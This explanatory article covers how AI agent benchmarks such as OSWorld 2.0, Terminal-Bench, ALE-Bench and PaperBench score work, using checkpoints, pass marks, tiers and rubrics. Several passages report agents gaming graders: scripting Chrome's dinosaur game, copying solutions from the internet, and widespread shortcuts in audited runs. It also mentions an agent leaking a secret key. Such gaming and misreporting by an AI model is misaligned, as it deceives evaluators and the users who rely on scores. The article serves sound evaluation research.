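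Grading an agent on unstated expectations is fair only if the agent could have discovered them. SWE-bench made the mistake of testing for some that it couldn't. One test required the name `get_annotation`, which a developer invented while writing the fix. In contrast, the function for counting characters that METR's agent failed to reuse was already in the library, and it is fair to expect a good programmer to look for such a function. Most of a project's conventions are visible in the same way. If a benchmark enforces a reviewer's private preferences, however, an agent can meet them only by luck.

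Other expectations are reasonable but specific to certain projects. METR points out that stdlib-js and Hypothesis are mature projects with hundreds of contributors, and that many software projects demand much less documentation and testing. Standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. METR says tidy, well-documented code could matter less if agents do most of the maintenance, but thinks this somewhat unlikely because these qualities help as any project grows.

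Mergeability is a better definition of success than passing the tests for measuring how much of an agent's work a project could use without repairs, but a worse one for judging whether a model can solve a problem at all. Adding a single sentence about documentation to the prompt might turn a failure into a success. The difference matters particularly in safety assessments, because someone who uses an agent to write an attack tool needs it to work but doesn't need a maintainer to accept it. A low merge rate would therefore be poor evidence that the model can't help.

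## How OSWorld moved from one verdict to many checkpoints

Much office work produces no code for a grader to run. The result may be a changed setting, an edited spreadsheet or a submitted web form. OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024, grades such work by inspecting the computer after the agent stops. The original version usually gives one verdict per task. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, checks an average of 27 conditions per task and reports two scores, which can rank the same agents differently.

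### One script for each task

OSWorld has 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, the office suite LibreOffice and the code editor VS Code. The median task takes a person about two minutes. The agent works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, so every run can start from the same saved state. A run has three stages:

1. The benchmark restores the saved state and opens the files or programs that the task needs.
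2. The agent looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard until it stops or runs out of steps.
3. A script written for that task reads the relevant files or settings and compares them with the expected result.

In one task, the user wants to remove anything Amazon may have saved to track them. The script reads the browser's cookies, small pieces of data that websites store there, and passes the run if none belongs to amazon.com. It doesn't matter which menus the agent used. But an agent that deletes every cookie also passes, although doing so would probably log the user out of every other website.

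Most scripts return pass or fail, but some can give partial credit, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld* page notes, so a published "success rate" can include a few partial scores. As on WebArena, some tasks are impossible by design. In *Qwen-CUA*, Shuai Bai, Tianyi Bai and colleagues (2026) tested their computer-use model on 360 tasks, 32 of which were impossible. An agent that gave up on every task in that set would score about 9%.

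### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release but still collected about 300 issues afterwards. In July 2025 it released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. The repairs dealt with changed websites, unclear instructions and scripts that rejected valid solutions.

Dong and colleagues audited OSWorld runs from the repaired version and found that its scripts still rejected some valid solutions. They also found a task about the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. No agent could do the task, because the folder where the system keeps power supply information was empty. An agent that correctly reported the problem would presumably fail too, because the benchmark's designers hadn't intended the task to be impossible.

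Another eight tasks use Google Drive and can fail during set-up, through no fault of the agent. On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab allows testers to leave them out and report results on 361 tasks.

Faults like these matter more as agents improve, because tasks that nobody can pass make up a growing share of the remaining failures. By August 2026, the best agent system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on its own. These scores left little room to distinguish strong agents, and the tasks were too short to show whether an agent could handle an afternoon's work.

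### Twenty-seven checks on the finished work

*OSWorld 2.0* followed in June 2026 with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 31 websites for the benchmark, including imitations of an email service, a bank and a team chat, so that they could control the contents.

In one task, a researcher wants to claim back the costs of a conference and a talk. The agent has to read the employer's policy, find the receipts in an email inbox, check them against bank charges and take an employee number from an old claim. It then has to fill in a new claim, upload supporting documents and submit the claim. One receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent could easily copy the wrong amount. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what the claim should contain.

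With a single verdict, an agent that never opened the claim form would get the same score as one that forgot a receipt. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into an average of 27.25 *checkpoints*, conditions that the grader checks separately. The grader checks them all against the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. For the imitation websites, it reads the stored data and uploaded files directly.

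Scripts do most of the checking. Model judges assess things such as whether an edited image looks right or an email suits its context, using a list of yes-or-no criteria. Their checks account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of a task's score. Yuan and colleagues compared four candidate judges with human labels on 20 tasks, using three saved states per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts matched the human labels on 98.5% of checkpoints, compared with 93.0% to 94.9% for the other candidates, and it became the judge for the published runs.

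Even a small error rate matters when a task has this many checks. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 1% of the checkpoints an agent has met, and these errors are independent. A perfect run with 27 checkpoints would lose only one point of partial credit on average but have a 24% chance of being marked incomplete.

### Auditing for false passes and false fails

Yuan and colleagues checked each task in three stages. First, a coding agent wrote tests that tried the expected solutions against the scoring rules. Two people then completed the task independently and checked whether the instructions were sufficient and the checkpoints covered the main work. Finally, several leading AI agents attempted the task, which could reveal solutions that its author hadn't foreseen.

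To find false passes, the team looked for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked, such as tampering with files or browser storage. In one example, the task asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, it can give credit for a driving route through the same places, so it also has to check the mode of travel.

To find false fails, they looked for correct work that lost credit over harmless differences, such as formatting. Where they could anticipate the acceptable answers, they made the script more flexible or used a model judge with narrow criteria. Otherwise, they tightened the instructions or removed the task.

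Some grading errors remained after these audits. In a visa application task, Claude Opus 4.7 found that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It requested a new certificate from the simulated user, checked it and submitted the application. It still lost credit because the grader converted entries to a standard form incorrectly.

Labels for 432 runs by four models give a rougher sign that problems remain. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the labels, and people checked them. In 168 runs (39%), the problems plausibly included a mismatch between the task's intended state and what the environment or grader had recorded. This label also covers expired sessions and missing files, and it doesn't mean that 39% of the scores were wrong. It is still common enough to justify an independent audit of the individual verdicts.

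A correct final state can also be poor evidence of the ability being tested. One task uses Chrome's dinosaur game to test whether an agent can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. Outcome validity holds because the score met the target, but the run is weak evidence that the model could play by reacting to the screen itself.

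### What 20.6% and 54.8% mean together

The best agent in Yuan and colleagues' tests was Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, allowed to batch several actions into one step. It completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints met on each task. Some checkpoints carry more weight than others.

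A simple model shows how far apart these two numbers are. Suppose every task has 27.25 equally weighted checkpoints, all equally hard, and meeting one has no bearing on the others. If the agent meets each checkpoint with probability *p*, it completes a task with probability *p*^27.25. To complete 20.6% of tasks, it would need:

**p = 0.206^(1 ÷ 27.25) ≈ 0.94**

The agent would have to meet about 94% of all checkpoints, but Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit. If it met each checkpoint independently at that lower rate, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million.

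The successes must therefore be concentrated in some runs and the failures in others, either because some tasks or runs go much better than others as a whole or because one mistake causes several checkpoints to fail. A mix of easy and hard checkpoints within each task can't explain the gap, because for a given average pass rate, uneven difficulty makes completing the task less likely. Two independent checkpoints with a 50% chance each will both pass 25% of the time, but if the chances are 90% and 10%, both will pass only 9% of the time.

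Both probably contribute. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of the four models compared completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which take more than about two and three-quarter hours. One mistake can also lead to others. In a task about purchase orders, messages arrive that change the budget and the approved supplier, and an agent that misses one may fill in several rows incorrectly.

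The two scores also show how far the agent got on the tasks it didn't finish. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, which leaves 34.2 points for the other 79.4% of tasks. An unfinished task therefore earned an average of 34.2 ÷ 79.4, or 43%, of its credit. That is further from completion than Yuan and colleagues' description of strict completion as the hard "last mile" suggests.

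### When the two scores disagree

Qwen-CUA-Max, which Alibaba's Qwen team developed with XLANG Lab, completed slightly more tasks than Opus 4.8 but earned less partial credit. The table compares both models with other runs from the benchmark's paper. The last column uses the calculation above.

| System | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
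| Qwen-CUA-Max | One | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

The lead of 0.6 points in completion is worth less than one task out of 108, which is too little to call either system better. The set-ups also differ. Qwen-CUA-Max saw only screenshots and took one action at a time, while the higher-scoring Opus 4.8 run could batch its actions. Qwen-CUA-Max leads on both scores against the Opus 4.8 run with single actions. Those two set-ups are more alike, but the Claude runs had a limit of 500 steps, and Bai and colleagues give no limit for their OSWorld 2.0 test.

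XLANG Lab also contributed to both the model and the benchmark. Bai and colleagues trained their models on about 40,000 tasks, some with simulated users based on those in OSWorld 2.0. Training with simulated users is a legitimate way to teach an agent to ask for missing information, but it may also have made the models unusually familiar with the benchmark's format.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are a clearer example because both could batch actions under the same 500-step limit. GPT-5.5 scored 0.6 points higher on partial credit, but Opus 4.7 completed 5.2 percentage points more of the 108 tasks, a difference of between five and six tasks. Even that gap is uncertain, because if the tasks are a sample of similar work, a completion rate of about 20% has a 95% margin of error of nearly eight points in either direction. Repeating the runs would help separate luck from ability, but one pass through the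 benchmark with Opus 4.8 costs around $7,800, or about $72 a task.

### The latest scores

Scores have risen quickly since June. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists these among the highest, except for RSIAgent, whose developers report its scores separately:

| System | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Average credit on unfinished tasks | Differences in set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
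| RSIAgent | 42.7% | 79.0% | 63% | 82 tasks that run offline; practised beforehand |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% | August release, with tasks and grading modified |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% | Run by Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | – | Offline tasks from the August release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | – | Offline tasks; best of three runs |
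| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | 51% | August release; Meta's own harness |

Fable 5.1 completes about twice the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 did in June, and it gets further on the tasks it doesn't finish. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because XLANG Lab changed tasks and grading in its August release and Anthropic made further changes for its own run. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra comes from simulations of how long the agent would take, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Google's figure is the best of three runs, which tends to be higher than their average.

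RSIAgent combines two openly available models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, with a memory of what they have learned about the software. In *RSIAgent*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had the system use the benchmark's own tasks as a guide to create practice exercises before the test. Practice raised its partial credit from 72.0% to 79.0% and its completion rate from 37.8% to 42.7%. The system wasn't given the correct answers, but most other agents in the table attempted the tasks without practising first. So its score is better evidence of what an agent can achieve after practising a particular job than of how it would handle a new one.

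The choice of score affects the ranking here too. Simular's agent is six points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial credit but almost four points behind on completion. Steel.dev ranks by partial credit, while Epoch AI's chart uses completion, so readers of the two sites can reach different conclusions about which agent is better.

### What partial credit is worth

Partial credit is most informative when agents complete few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% of the tasks and MiniMax M3 completed 4.6%, a difference of only four tasks. Their partial scores of 41.5% and 22.3% show much more clearly that Sonnet got further. A developer can use such differences to see whether a change to an agent is helping, long before the agent can complete whole tasks.

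But progress on the checkpoints doesn't always mean more finished tasks. When Yuan and colleagues raised Sonnet 4.6 from medium to maximum reasoning, its partial credit rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. That drop is a single task and may be chance, but someone who needed finished tasks would have paid for a good deal of extra reasoning without getting more of them.

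The same score can also represent very different results. In the reimbursement task, one run took 493 steps, submitted the claim and scored 0.76. It made mistakes with the location used for the daily allowance and left some images out of the supporting documents. A finance office might send the claim back or pay the wrong amount.

With 27 equally weighted checkpoints, a run that gets everything right but never presses the submit button would score 96%, yet the researcher would receive no money. If the agent says the claim is still a draft, the researcher can submit it with one click, and the work is worth nearly as much as a finished claim. If the agent says it has submitted the claim, the researcher may not discover the problem until the deadline has passed. A score based only on the final state would be the same in both cases.

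Partial credit also depends on how the task's author divides up the work. Ten checkpoints for ten easy fields on a form would reward an agent that copies names and dates but can't work out what to claim. The author can give the important checkpoints more weight, or give no credit unless the agent submits the form, but then has to decide how much each part of the job is worth.

Strict completion avoids most of these judgements but has its own weaknesses. An agent fails the whole task if a single image is missing or if a grading error wrongly fails one checkpoint. Full credit also doesn't guarantee that the agent did no harm. Yuan and colleagues ran safety checks on some tasks and found that an agent could upload a project successfully but expose a secret access key in one of its files. They report such side effects separately from the task scores.

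The completion rate is the better guide for work that an agent does unsupervised, because nobody is there to find and fix its mistakes. Partial credit is more relevant when a person will take over, but it doesn't measure how much work is left. METR's estimates of how many minutes a programmer would need to fix an agent's code come closer to measuring that. A similar estimate for OSWorld 2.0 would distinguish a draft that needs one click from a claim that someone has to check line by line.

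## What a pass mark throws away on Terminal-Bench and ALE-Bench

OSWorld 2.0's partial credit separates agents that fall short of finishing a task, but every agent that finishes gets the same full score. Some results can keep improving after that point. In query-optimize, a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. After the agent stops, the test times the new query and passes the run if the time is below a threshold. The test then discards the measurement, so a query that barely beats the threshold and one that runs ten times faster both score 1.

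Dong, Zhan and Hu found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 work this way. They argue that this helps explain why leading agents' scores bunch together, which people usually attribute to the tasks having become too easy. They re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that one verdict per task carries too little information to rank similar agents and gives no credit for beating the pass mark.

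Query-optimize also had a mismatch between its instructions, which called for a PostgreSQL query, and its tests, which expected Spark SQL, a different dialect. Terminal-Bench (2026) rewrote the task for version 2.1, which repaired 28 tasks in all.

### Ties among the leading agents

Suppose an agent passes 78% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If those tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of its score is:

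**√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points**

Neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks.

This calculation overstates the uncertainty in a comparison between two agents, because both attempted the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Suppose there are 50 such tasks, and one agent passed 26 of them and the other passed 24. The gap is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 if the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks. Even with the smaller error, a 26–24 split is no evidence that either agent is better.

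Dong, Zhan and Hu used paired tests to sort agents into *tiers*, groups of agents that a benchmark can't distinguish from one another. They went down each ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. A correction for the number of comparisons kept the chance of any false split to about 5%.

In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, although a second tier appeared in 59% of the checks that resampled the tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0's top ten also formed a single tier. OSWorld-Verified's top ten formed two tiers, based on the seven agents with results for each task. The researchers could not separate any agent from the one directly below it on any of the three leaderboards.

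On SWE-bench Verified, the test would detect a difference of about 6.3 points four times out of five, so it isn't especially weak, but the largest gap between neighbouring agents was 1.4 points. Each of the top ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, so they all still had tasks left to fail. Together they solved 91%, which means they failed partly different tasks.

Stronger tests don't settle the order of agents next to each other in the ranking. When Dong, Zhan and Hu applied the strengthened SWE-bench tests to the top 30 agents, 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs with different scores swapped places. Deleting the same share of passes at random swapped about as many pairs. The stronger tests did narrow the top tier from 23 agents to five, so they can identify the leading group.

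The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 on Harbor, the system that runs the benchmark, had the same problem in September 2026. Its top five entries scored between 85.8% and 87.4%, each with a margin of 1.4 to 1.9 points. The gap between first and fifth place was equivalent to fewer than two of the 89 tasks. Grouping such entries into tiers would be more honest than ranking them.

### When nearly half the runs beat the human

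More tasks or repeated runs would reduce this kind of error, but they wouldn't give an agent credit for exceeding the pass mark. Dong, Zhan and Hu use ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, to demonstrate this second problem. Agents write programs to find the best solution they can, and the benchmark's official result is their average contest performance. By that measure, the top ten models form three tiers.

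The researchers then graded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten merged into one tier. Nearly half of all the runs had beaten the median human, but the new grade gave no credit for how far they beat it.

Partial credit up to the pass mark didn't help separate the top models, because most of the differences between them were above it. Keeping the pass mark and adding credit only for the margin above it restored all three tiers. The exact number of tiers is uncertain with just 40 contests, but the top ten models split into at least two tiers in 99.6% of resamples.

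The experiment shows how much information a benchmark can lose by using a pass mark. It isn't a criticism of ALE-Bench's official scores, which don't use this pass mark.

### Thirteen tasks with the measurements kept

To see whether Terminal-Bench loses similar information, Dong, Zhan and Hu re-ran 13 of its 18 threshold tasks. Their only change to the tests was to print the number each one measures. Four models each attempted every task three times, for 156 runs in total. Each run had its own processor core, which makes the timings easier to compare.

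Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate. All their runs passed a task called portfolio-optimization, but Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, while the other two models each had a median of 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution. On a task about recovering a machine-learning model, the best of the three had a median error of 0.016 and the worst had 0.60, more than thirty times as high. Across all the tasks, 69% of passing runs beat the reference solution.

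These differences on individual tasks are large, but they barely changed the overall ranking. Pass rates separated three of the six pairs of models, and the measured quantities separated four. The additional pair was Opus 5 and Gemini, and that difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at passing runs. Three attempts per task are too few to say which of the tied models is generally better.

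The differences also matter only if the person who set the task wants the best possible result. If the instruction is to get a query under two seconds, an agent that stops at 1.9 seconds has done what it was told. Giving another agent more credit for reaching 0.2 seconds would grade both on an unstated preference. A benchmark that scores the measured time should therefore tell the agent that faster is better.

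### Harder versions and higher pass marks

When scores bunch together, benchmark designers usually release a harder version. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026, replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones. According to Terminal-Bench, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on version 3.0. The top two agents on version 3.0 were still only 0.6 points apart, at 34.4% and 33.8%.

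Scores on a new version of a benchmark also can't be compared directly with older scores. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined 57 reports that seven AI developers published with their flagship models. Only about a third of the results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same developer's previous flagship. The rest came from a different benchmark, version, set of tasks or harness.

Researchers can test a higher pass mark on ALE-Bench without changing the tasks, because any contest score can be compared with any pass mark. Dong, Zhan and Hu raised the pass mark from the median human's score to the contest winner's. This split the top ten of the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest. A pass mark chosen to separate those older models left the newer top ten tied. Each pass mark distinguished agents only within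 a limited range of ability.

This argument is weaker against new versions than against higher pass marks, because Terminal-Bench 3.0 added different kinds of work as well as difficulty, and the ALE-Bench experiment doesn't simulate new tasks.

Terminal-Bench now changes its tasks continually. Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. The team removed eight tasks, two of them because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts. It calls such tasks saturated because they no longer separate models. That is true of their pass rates, but models could pass a task like portfolio-optimization every time with results that differ by a factor of eight. Recording those results might let the team keep some tasks it would otherwise drop.

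The team also raised the time limit for every task to eight hours, so leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, which makes its scores less noisy.

The current version of Terminal-Bench is 4.1, according to the official instructions for running it as of late November 2026. When the team changes the first number, testers must run their agents again, and when it changes the second, the graders have changed and testers can regrade stored runs. Regrading is possible because, since version 3.0, the tests run on copies of the files the agent left behind, in a separate container (an isolated software environment).

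In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page with 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points. That margin covers only the variation between repeated runs. If the score is used to predict success on other similar tasks, the choice of 66 tasks could add a standard error of up to six points.

### A score with room above the reference

Giving credit for results above the pass mark requires a common scale. A runtime in seconds and a contest score in the millions can't simply be averaged together, and even ALE-Bench's own scores have no common range. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore compares them only within each task.

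Dong, Zhan and Hu place each result on a scale with two fixed points. The baseline, J_base, scores 0 and the reference, J_ref, scores 1. The agent's own result is J. They derive the scale from two requirements:

- The unit of measurement shouldn't matter, so the score has to depend on the ratio x = J ÷ J_base.
- Successive improvements should add up. If one change multiplies the result by x and another by y, the score for both together should be f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

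The only continuous functions that meet the second requirement have the form f(x) = k log x. Giving the reference a score of 1 fixes k at 1 ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base), which leads to:

**score = log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base)**

Negative scores become 0 and scores above 3 become 3. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks.

Suppose the original query takes 100 seconds and the reference solution takes 50. An agent that gets it down to 25 seconds scores log(0.25) ÷ log(0.5) = 2, because it has halved the time twice and the reference halved it once. Other runtimes give these scores:

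| Runtime of the agent's query | Score before the limits | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | −0.26 | 0 |
| 100 seconds (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 80 seconds | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 50 seconds (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 25 seconds | 2 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 3.32 | 3 |

A linear scale would be simpler, but its scores depend on whether the tester measures time or speed. In seconds, the agent's 25-second query saves 75 and the reference saves 50, so the agent scores 1.5. In queries per second, the baseline is 0.01, the reference 0.02 and the agent 0.04, so the same query scores 3. The logarithmic score is 2 in both cases.

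A few tasks can also dominate a linear score. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the logarithmic score.

Requiring improvements to add up is a judgement about value. Going from 100 seconds to 50 saves twice as much time as going from 50 to 25, yet each step earns one point. That suits someone who wants to know how many queries a server can handle, since each step doubles that number. Someone who runs the query once a day might reasonably value the first step more.

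The upper limit of 3 is a convention that guards against weak reference solutions. If the reference is only 0.1% faster than the baseline, an agent that doubles the speed would score about 693 without a limit. Dong, Zhan and Hu found a task with a reference this weak in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, and calculated that it would account for a third of the total score. They advise leaving such tasks out, and replacing the reference if many runs reach the limit. On ALE-Bench, the limit affected 4% of runs, and changing or removing it made little difference to the ranking.

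The score leaves out cost, which is reported separately and can distinguish agents with identical pass rates. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 58.2% each, but a full set of runs cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol. On ALE-Bench, however, combining quality and cost into one number produced a ranking that mostly reflected cost and ran against the models' contest ratings.

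### Where the extra credit doesn't help

The new score separated more agents on some benchmarks than on others. The table compares the number of tiers under three ways of grading the same runs:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
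| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, in which contestants build models to make predictions from data. A run passes if its result would have earned a medal. Pass/fail results separated the top ten models into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into only three. Only about one run in nine beat the reference, a gold medal, so there was little to gain from giving credit for how far a run beat it. Extreme values on some competitions' measures also added noise. The researchers used a linear scale with the same limits because the logarithmic formula doesn't work for measures without a natural zero, and many of those measures have none.

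A benchmark can keep detailed measurements and still fail to distinguish models if it averages those measurements badly. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average in which very low values count heavily, so failed tasks dominate it. That score puts all seven models in a single tier, while plain pass/fail grading separates them into four.

Many tasks produce no measurement that a pass mark could discard. Dong, Zhan and Hu found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. With samples this small, up to 10–15% of the tasks in those benchmarks could still have one. A flight booking is either in the database or missing, and the test doesn't grade its quality. The maintainers' reviews show that some bug fixes are better than others, but the unit tests don't measure the difference. The remedies for these benchmarks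 are more tasks, more runs and more accurate graders.

### Runs that game the grader

Agents can exploit any automatic grader. On Terminal-Bench, the most common form of reward hacking is finding a solution on the internet. The benchmark's rules use the word "cheating" only for actions by the people who submit results, such as altering the benchmark to favour their agent. The team announced that a model would review every passing run in a submission, and that any run that had gamed the task would score 0. Submitters can challenge the decision.

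Gaming can raise a score substantially. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks. They found evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67% of the runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science. Where they could compare scores obtained with and without a shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00, where 1.00 is the difference between complete failure and full marks. These comparisons come from tasks where a shortcut had worked, so they don't measure average inflation across a benchmark.

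Shao and colleagues also distinguish finding a shortcut from benefiting from it. An agent may read a file it shouldn't have seen but not use the contents, so its score can still be valid. Auditors have to establish that the shortcut was available, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result.

A graded score increases the reward for gaming the benchmark. Under pass/fail grading, a gamed run gets the same 1 as an honest pass, but under graded scoring with a limit of 3, it could score three times as much as a run that matches the reference. For example, a query that returns the wrong rows might be extremely fast, and without a check on the rows it would look like the best solution.

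Dong, Zhan and Hu therefore keep a strict pass/fail check, which they call the *gate*, in front of the graded score. It covers whatever the result must satisfy, such as correct output and no tampering with the test. A run that fails the gate scores 0 however good its measurement looks. A correct query that is no faster than the baseline also scores 0, and the average score alone can't distinguish it from a failed run, so they would report the share of runs that pass the gate first and the average graded score second.

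The gate has to be stronger than many of today's tests. In the re-run of Terminal-Bench, which used the original tests as the gate, two GPT-5.3-Codex runs passed by reward hacking. Both stood out once the tests printed the measurements, so keeping them can also help reviewers find runs to check more closely.

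## How PaperBench and OfficeVal score files and code against weighted rubrics

Slide decks and research code are harder to measure than a query's runtime, and two good submissions may have little in common. Benchmarks for this kind of work usually have experts write a rubric in advance. The rubric splits the work into items that a script or a model judge can check one at a time, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. The same verdicts can give a score of 0.8 under one formula and zero under another.

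### PaperBench's tree of requirements

OpenAI released *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025 to measure how well agents can reproduce AI research, using 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at the authors' code or the rubric. It has to write its own code and a script that runs the experiments. After the agent stops, the grader copies the agent's files to a fresh computer and runs the script there to separate real results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

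The rubric for each paper is a tree. At the top is the broadest requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Each requirement splits into narrower ones until an expert could check a single one in less than 15 minutes. A model judge marks these end points, called *leaves*, as pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, with between 69 and 1,963 for each paper, and there are three kinds:

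- *Code development*: the code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- *Execution*: the script ran a particular step.
- *Result match*: the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Every requirement has a weight for its importance relative to the others in its branch. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the grader repeats this calculation up to the top. Here is a small invented tree for a paper that proposes a new training method:

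| Branch (weight) | Leaves (weight) and verdicts | Branch score |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up (1) | Data prepared (1): pass; model loaded (1): pass | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Method (3) | Training procedure correct (2): pass; error measure correct (1): fail | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Main experiment (2) | Experiment ran (1): pass; new method beat the old one (3): fail | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

**Score = (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.67 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.58**

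A leaf's share of the total is the product of its shares at each level. The leaf about the new method beating the old one is worth 2/6 × 3/4, or 25%. Multiplying shares keeps a branch from dominating the score just because its author split it into many leaves. In one PaperBench rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are about execution, so counting every leaf equally would mostly measure whether the agent's script ran all the steps.

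The weights are judgements, and changing them changes the score. If the main experiment had a weight of 4 instead of 2, the same work would score 0.50. Each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same paper would be just as valid.

### A replication score without replicated results

In the invented tree, an agent that wrote all the code correctly but never ran the main experiment would score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. That is more than the agent in the example, which did run it. Something similar happened in the first PaperBench results:

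| | Code development | Execution | Result match | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, kept working until time ran out | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop early | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

o1 earned almost all of its 24.4% score for writing code, so the score does not mean that it reproduced a quarter of the papers' findings. The people were machine-learning researchers who had a PhD or were studying for one. Their score is the best of three attempts at each paper after 48 hours of work, and they too matched few results.

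Starace and colleagues included the code and execution leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. With result leaves alone, every model they tested would have scored close to zero. Developers have long since replaced the models scored at launch, so those scores help explain how the scoring works but don't indicate what agents can do now.

Later scores aren't always comparable with these. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code leaves and doesn't run the agent's script. For o1, the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports results on a subset of Code-Dev, with agents limited to one hour.

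### Checking PaperBench's judge against people

Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so OpenAI used its o3-mini model as the judge. For each leaf, the judge gets the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the files are too long to read at once, it ranks them and reads the most relevant ones.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge against people's leaf-by-leaf grades of partial replications of five papers. The judge had an *F1 score* of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of leaves deserving a pass that got one. Grading a submission with o3-mini cost about $66, while the researchers estimated that an expert would cost $1,200.

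The judge did best on result leaves, with an F1 score of 0.94, and worst on code leaves, with 0.72. Agents earn most of their credit on code leaves, so the overall score depends heavily on the judge's least reliable verdicts. It is hard to tell whether code is correct without running it, and the judge only reads the text.

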